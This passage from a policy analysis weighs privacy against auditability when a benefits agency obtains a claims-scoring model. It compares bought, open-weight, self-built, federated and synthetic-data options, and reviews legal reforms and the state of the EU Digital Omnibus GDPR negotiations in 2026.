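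### Who bears the costs

People lose privacy when an agency uses their files without good reason, and people wrongly flagged by a model lose the chance to have the error found when nobody can inspect it. In welfare systems these are often the same people. The Dutch authority stressed that a parent who needs the childcare allowance can't refuse to hand over data, and the model may also select that parent for a check. Trading oversight for privacy, or privacy for oversight, can therefore leave the parent worse off.

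However, the groups do not overlap completely. In January 2020, the office's system still recorded a dual nationality for 110,000 Dutch citizens, and only 3,400 of them, about 3 per cent, had applied for childcare allowance. The others faced no risk from the childcare model, though some may have claimed other benefits. For most of them, storing their nationality reduced their privacy but did not directly affect their payments.

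In the running example, if the agency trains its model on closed files, former claimants lose some privacy so that the agency can check current claimants more accurately. If it buys a closed product instead, former claimants keep that privacy, but current claimants are scored by a model that is harder to challenge. The officials who choose usually experience neither harm, which is a good reason to consult claimants first.

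### Five options for the benefits agency

The table compares five ways to get a claims model, assuming that the agency publishes what it lawfully can and lets auditors work on its premises.

| Option | Exposure of personal data | Agency's access | Auditor's access | Public's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed bought product | None for past claimants; current claims may go to the supplier | Queries, and whatever the contract grants | Records and results; code only if the contract or the law allows | Documents and group results |
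| Open-weight model on the agency's servers | Low if the agency does not train it; high if it trains on full files | Queries and parameters, but rarely the original training data | Same as the agency | Group results; the base model, if the agency names it |
| Simple self-built model | Moderate: past claims, used inside the agency | Everything | Everything | Code, variables, weights and group results |
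| Federated training | Moderate: past claims at every agency, with possible leaks through updates | Final model and its own records | Everything, but only by visiting each agency | Same as for the self-built model |
| Training on synthetic data | Moderate: the generator learns from past claims, and its output may leak | Everything | Everything, plus a training file that is easier to share | Same as for the self-built model, possibly with the training file |

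Several versions of these options expose more data than the simple self-built model and are also harder to inspect. The clearest example is a proprietary product that the supplier runs on its own servers and fine-tunes on the agency's closed claims. It uses the same files as the self-built model, but sends them to another organisation and gives auditors less access. An agency with a legal basis for this arrangement probably also has one for building its own model.

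If the agency has enough checked claims of its own, federated training is also worse for both privacy and oversight than training on those claims alone, because it adds possible leaks and makes errors harder to trace. With only 1,000 checked claims, as in the earlier example, the agency faces a trade-off between federated training, which exposes less data, and pooling the records, which makes inspection easier.

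Synthetic data has a similar problem when the agency's own staff do all the work, because the generator still needs the real files and adds a possible source of leaks and errors. Synthetic data makes more sense when outside developers would otherwise see real claims.

An open-weight language model is a poor choice for scoring claims. It hasn't been trained on which of the agency's claims contained errors, so the agency would probably have to train it on past cases. If that training included caseworkers' notes, the agency would expose more data than a simple model needs and get a system much harder to interpret. But a weighted sum of forty variables can't summarise letters, and for that task the open-weight model still compares well with a closed assistant.

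This leaves one difficult choice, between the simple self-built model, which is much easier to inspect, and a bought product that is never trained on the agency's files, which better protects former claimants. If the agency builds its own model, it can reduce the loss of privacy by using less data. Suppose it has 200,000 closed files with 300 entries each, or 60 million entries. If a pilot shows that 10,000 files and 40 variables are enough, the final training set has 400,000 entries, less than 1 per cent of the total. A model with 40 variables would also be easier to explain than one with 300.

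Random checks without a model would expose less data than any of the five options and be easier to inspect. The agency should therefore measure how many more errors a model finds than random checks do before deciding that it needs one.

### Proposals to change the law

#### Explicit authority to train

Parliament could state in the social-security statute that the agency may train models on its own records. This would have resolved the doubt about NAV's legal basis and would remove one reason to buy a closed product. The law would not need to name every model, because the GDPR allows one statute, if it is clear enough, to support several uses of data, as the Dutch authority noted when it imposed its fine.

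The main objection is that a broad permission may legalise too much. SyRI had its own legislation, and the court still found that it violated human rights. The childcare benefits office also had a statutory task, but its use of nationality was unlawful because it failed the necessity requirement. A new statute should therefore keep that requirement and specify which data the agency may use.

Legal authority to train a model also doesn't oblige an agency to show it to anyone. The Dutch office trained a model on its own cases, as NAV wanted to, and told the public almost nothing about it. Legislators could allow training only if the agency publishes the model's variables and its error rates for each group, and keeps old versions for auditors.

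#### A right to use data for audits

Legislators could also give independent auditors and researchers a clear right to use claim records to test public systems. The EU's new exception for bias testing does not give them this right, because it bars other parties from the sensitive data. Such a right would make it harder for an agency to refuse an audit by citing the GDPR.

More people would also handle sensitive records, and a later government might use data collected for an equality audit to find foreign claimants. Secure research environments and a ban on using the data for decisions about individuals would reduce these risks, but the legislature could later repeal the ban.

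A right limited to AI would not cover simpler systems such as the points table used for Dutch student grants. Latvia made a related objection in comments published by the Council of the EU, arguing that a proposed exception for sensitive data in AI development would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

The law should also require agencies to keep a record of the searches and settings they used, with personal details removed where possible, because a right to audit is of little use if the evidence is gone. Nobody could then cite the GDPR again as a reason for deleting a table of totals.

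#### Looser definitions

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to narrow what counts as personal data. Under the proposal, if the benefits agency replaces names with codes and sends the file to a supplier that has no realistic way to identify anyone, the file could fall outside the GDPR for the supplier. It would still be personal data for the agency, which holds the key. In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB already accepts in principle that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another, so the dispute is partly about how widely to apply that idea.

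A narrower definition of personal data could make it easier for auditors to receive coded claims. But it would also make it easier for suppliers to collect those claims for their own products, and the GDPR's duties would no longer apply to what suppliers did with them. A supplier might no longer need a processor contract, which gives the agency its audit rights, and a regulator might find it harder to demand records. There would also still be a risk that people could be re-identified from the claims.

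### Where the EU's amendments stand

These changes to the GDPR are not yet law. They are in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus from the AI Act amendments adopted in 2026. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they rejected the new definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes.

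Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the governments want to let companies rely on their legitimate interests for AI training, with a right for people to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position. Germany's reasons included the rules on cookies and the lack of a prior impact assessment, so its vote is weak evidence of its view on AI training.

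The EU's data-protection authorities had opposed the narrower definition in a joint opinion. White quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor's warning that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed an earlier draft that dropped this change, along with changes to the rules on automated decisions and the definition of scientific research.

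Other civil-society groups are still opposed. In *KI*, the campaign group noyb accuses the governments of putting AI companies' profits before Europeans' fundamental rights. In November a broad coalition urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification, according to LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

Supporters of looser rules are dissatisfied too. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) favors a legal basis for AI development but criticizes governments for dropping a provision that would have given a body other than the EDPB a say in interpreting what counts as personal data. The article argues that the provision would have countered an enforcement culture that resists any real limit on the term.

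The European Parliament has not yet adopted its own position. Once it does, it will negotiate with the EU governments. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Rudl expected a position in February 2027, but in December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that talks within the Parliament had paused because of a split in the Parliament's largest political group.

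### More use or more inspection

The governments' plan for AI training would do little for a benefits agency that wants to build its own model, because nothing in the reported position lets public authorities rely on legitimate interests for their tasks. Agencies would still need a statute, while their suppliers could train more freely, so buying would become more attractive compared with building. The effect may be small, since many companies already rely on legitimate interests, but it would favour the systems that are hardest to inspect.

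The proposed exception for sensitive data has the same limitation. According to a note from the Council of the EU, the Commission meant it for sensitive data that remain in a training set even though the developer did not want them. The benefits agency needs the health data in its disability files to decide claims, so a model trained on those files would probably not qualify.

Some changes to data-protection rules could reduce inspection. A European Trade Union Institute study, summarised in *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data-protection rights and could make misuse of their data harder to uncover. Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. Benefit claimants could lose a similar tool if legislators narrow the right of access.

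Looser data-protection rules would increase inspection where those rules are the obstacle, for example where a statute does not let researchers use claim records. Elsewhere, an agency with more freedom to use data can still keep its code and error rates private. The Dutch childcare office had the records, the model and the scorecards, but the public learned how it used nationality only after outsiders forced it to answer questions.
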